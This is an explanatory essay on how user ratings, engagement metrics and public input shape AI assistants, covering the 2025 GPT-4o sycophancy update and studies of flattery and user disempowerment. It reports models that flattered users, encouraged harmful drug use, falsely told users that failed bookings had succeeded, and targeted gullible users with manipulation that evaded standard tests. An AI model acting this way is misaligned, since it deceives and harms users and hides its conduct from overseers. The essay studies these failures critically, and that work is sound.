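Anthropic and OpenAI each kept the final decision in their exercises. OpenAI defends its internal review by saying that participants judged single responses without considering wider risks. For example, someone might reasonably want help writing a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign sending millions of them, each tailored to its reader. A sample of 1,000 people also has no obvious authority over everyone else, and if a survey did bind a company, interest groups would try harder to influence it.

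A company that may ignore the public's answers can adopt only those it already agreed with and call the result public input. It also chooses the questions and the participants. Anthropic describes its 2026 constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it helps people give useful feedback. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that external experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology helped to write it. OpenAI says it is investing in ways for the public to comment on its Model Spec. Publishing these documents lets people object to them, but doesn't oblige either company to change anything.

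A company could let the public influence its decisions without promising to follow every answer. It could say beforehand which questions the public will decide, and promise to publish a reason whenever it rejects an answer to any other question. OpenAI has taken a partial step by releasing its participants' responses to other researchers. If it also published its draft rules before each survey, outsiders could see which rules the answers had changed.

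## What user ratings taught deployed AI systems

The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI each reached about a thousand people. Developers get far more answers from ordinary use, because users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response. These ratings can also influence a model more directly than a survey does, since a developer can train on them without first turning them into a rule.

When developers train a language model on people's comparisons of responses, a reward model provides the scores, but developers can add scores from other sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several scores, called reward signals, for such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers can turn thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal in much the same way as comparisons.

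The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to shout at his brother. The main signal scores a candid response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on thumbs ratings scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid response scores higher, 0.68 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two responses tie when it makes up 40%.

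Ratings are good evidence when the user can check the result immediately, as when someone pastes in a spreadsheet formula and sees whether it works. The man who shouted at his brother doesn't yet know how things will turn out between them, so he can only rate how the response strikes him now. A model trained on such ratings learns to produce whatever people like before they see the consequences. AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily *sycophancy*.

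Developers also track engagement, such as how often people come back. They often measure it in A/B tests, which give some users a new version and others the old one. Choosing the version with higher engagement has an effect similar to training on engagement, because both favour whatever brings people back, whether or not it benefits them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people a week used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to its default model, GPT-4o, that changed the model's memory, added fresher data and introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

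Users noticed the change almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes complaints that ChatGPT was praising people excessively and treating them as geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

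Before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so the team had no figures to support its impression, and the company released the model based on the results it had.

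If OpenAI had held the update back, it would have put its own assessment ahead of what users said and did. In this case the employees' assessment was better, but users also helped expose the mistake within days by complaining in words. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging one response, and she may realise the praise is empty only after the chatbot has admired several of her bad ideas. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked the update.

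Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that by August OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The company still tracked how often people returned, which it regards as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

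Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was sycophantic too, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, and nobody can tell from them how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

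In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less, and some found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the April update can't show the effect of thumbs ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already isolated that effect in a simulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small safety-trained language model and trained it further on only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the new version in the next round.

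The simulated users brought four kinds of problem:

- They wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs.
- They were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- They asked a political question that gave away their own opinion.
- They wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.

Before this training, almost none of the model's responses were problematic, apart from some of its advice on trying harmful things. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

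Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The background information on these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

A developer could easily miss this in an A/B test. Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of responses both before and after training, while approval among the other 2% rises from 30% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a small improvement. An employee who writes to the model like a confident, independent person sees nothing wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

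The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues decided how their simulated users would rate responses, so their experiment shows what training does with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. It also had no other reward signal to restrain the model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, later ran a test closer to normal practice, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI system to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a personal decision, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the reward model scored highest did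 not much change how common harmful ones were. Using an ordinary reward model therefore didn't lead to the manipulation that Williams and colleagues saw, but it didn't reliably reduce milder problems either.

### Why people reward flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied the people who give the ratings. They began with 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong. Eleven AI models still told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases, on average.

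The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read a description of a conflict and either a flattering or a critical AI response to it, then answered as if they were the person involved. In the other, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Own quarrel |
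|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, putting matters right or changing one's own behaviour. People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on their ratings, or counted their return visits, would therefore encourage the flattery that made them less willing to apologise.

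Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, this is good evidence that flattery changed their views, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Participants reported what they intended to do, not what they did, and nobody heard the other side of their quarrels, so some may have been right not to apologise. For real quarrels, the effect on willingness to repair the relationship was also modest.

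The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. The conversation also affects people who can't rate it, such as a brother who never gets his apology.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

Experiments like these can't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use. In the main part of their study, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They couldn't observe most of this directly, so they looked for conversations that could cause disempowerment.

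Suppose a woman asks Claude about her boyfriend, who has been distant for a week. If Claude tells her that he is certainly seeing someone else, Claude may distort her view of reality. If it calls him toxic and tells her what she should value in a relationship, it may replace her value judgment with its own. If it writes a breakup message and she sends it unchanged, her action may not reflect what she wants.

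One Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of human judgements.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, in the December conversations | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where the user appeared to have been affected |
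|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for the responses they got, wanting to know whether they were wrong or what they should write, and they rarely objected.

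The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, except when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments. Some immediately regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and one recurring comment was "it wasn't me".

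This is partly circular as evidence that people change their minds once they see the results. The researchers often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are likely to rate the conversation poorly. Those who followed Claude's advice and were happy with it had less reason to say anything that would put them in this group. The comparison is also between different conversations, so it doesn't track how one person's opinion changed.

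Users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it still gave high ratings. Some ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most expressed no regret.

### What a classifier cannot learn from a transcript

A classifier that reads a conversation has only the user's account of her life. If she says that her boyfriend reads her messages and controls her money, and Claude calls this abusive, the classifier can't check whether she has described him accurately. It also has no access to her values, so it can't determine whether a message Claude wrote for her misrepresents her or expresses what she has been trying to say for months.

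Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they usually couldn't see what happened afterward. They found signs that reality distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of the December conversations, and that action distortion had in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. Even when a user clearly expresses regret, that doesn't show what she would have done without Claude, since she might have sent something worse.

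Small classification errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. The classifier rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave this rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The 95% agreement figure doesn't rule this out, because it counts any rating within one level of the human judgement as agreement. A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would disagree only with human judgements of "severe". The filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, so the true number of severe cases could be higher or lower. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

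The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year. Anthropic says it can't explain the rise, which might reflect changes in the models, in what people discuss with them or in who leaves ratings.

### Watching users and asking them

For the GPT-4o update, users' ratings and return visits agreed, but both were misleading. On social media, the two can disagree. Milli and colleagues compared feeds ranked by engagement with feeds ranked by what users said they wanted, and found that the two methods ranked posts differently.

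Someone might spend ten minutes reading a furious argument between strangers and wish she hadn't. A system that only watches what she reads will show her more arguments, but it may show her fewer if it asks her. Asking works here because she can recognise the problem as soon as she stops reading. Flattery is harder to correct by asking. A man who is told he was right to shout at his brother doesn't feel that anything has gone wrong, so if the developer asks him straight afterwards, he will sincerely say that the conversation helped.

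### Asking later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers ask willing users again days or weeks later. Their example is someone who repeatedly seeks reassurance about a romantic interest who sends ambiguous signals. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is clearly wrong, and each might get a thumbs-up, but after several weeks the user may wish he had faced the truth sooner. Asking him later could reveal this regret.

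Asking later works only if the user has discovered the mistake by then. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may be just as grateful to the chatbot a month later. Similarly, many participants in the Cambridge-Somerville study praised a programme that had left them worse off. Because an assistant can influence people's preferences, training on later answers could also reward it for making them content with whatever happened.

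Many people won't answer. Suppose 1,000 people follow an assistant's advice and 200 of them regret it. If 30% of the satisfied users reply to the follow-up but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer gets 260 replies, and fewer than 8% of them express regret, when the true figure is 20%.

A developer could instead ask for a rating after the user has had time to reflect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically, as people do in relationships. The assistant could also describe the brother's side of the quarrel, which flattering responses tend to leave out, before asking the man to rate its advice. This is quicker than waiting a month, but the man still has to guess how his brother will react, and fewer people would leave a rating.

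Measured outcomes depend less on users' opinions than ratings do. A developer could randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, then compare how many ended their quarrels or how they scored on an established life satisfaction questionnaire. Individual users can't make this comparison themselves. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, although people in one of them had readily followed the AI's personal advice.

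Training a model on such outcomes is harder. If a user's life improves over three months, the developer can't easily tell which of several hundred responses helped, or whether the cause was something else, such as a better job. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part. This would give faster feedback, but the assistant would then learn from another guess about what benefits people. For now, outcomes seem more useful for deciding whether to release a version than for scoring each response. Anderson and colleagues also want to use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

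### The return of paternalism

To train an AI system for people's well-being, someone has to decide which outcomes count as good. If a developer rewards an assistant when couples stay together, the assistant may encourage a woman to stay with a man she ought to leave. Critics therefore object that such a system would impose its developer's values on people.

Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose this kind of assistant for themselves. A user could pick a "concierge" that does what he asks, a "collaborator" that thinks a problem through with him, or a "coach" that challenges him. The coach would briefly explain its objections by referring to his goals or the evidence, and he could overrule it or switch roles at any time. By Gerald Dworkin's definition this isn't paternalism, because the user has consented. His choice is also a form of elicitation, since he tells the assistant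 in advance when he wants it to disagree.

They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. A bigger problem is that the people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask for it. Someone whose chatbot has agreed that he is a prophet has no reason to switch to a coach that would question this. The choice protects people who already know they tend to hear what they want to hear, but everyone else gets the default, which the developer has to set using its own judgment.

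OpenAI faced this problem again when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. Some users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. Some may have come to depend on its flattery, while others may have liked a warmer tone that did them no harm. Both groups would give it high ratings and return every day, so to tell them apart, OpenAI would have to ask what they used it for and find out how they were doing some months later.
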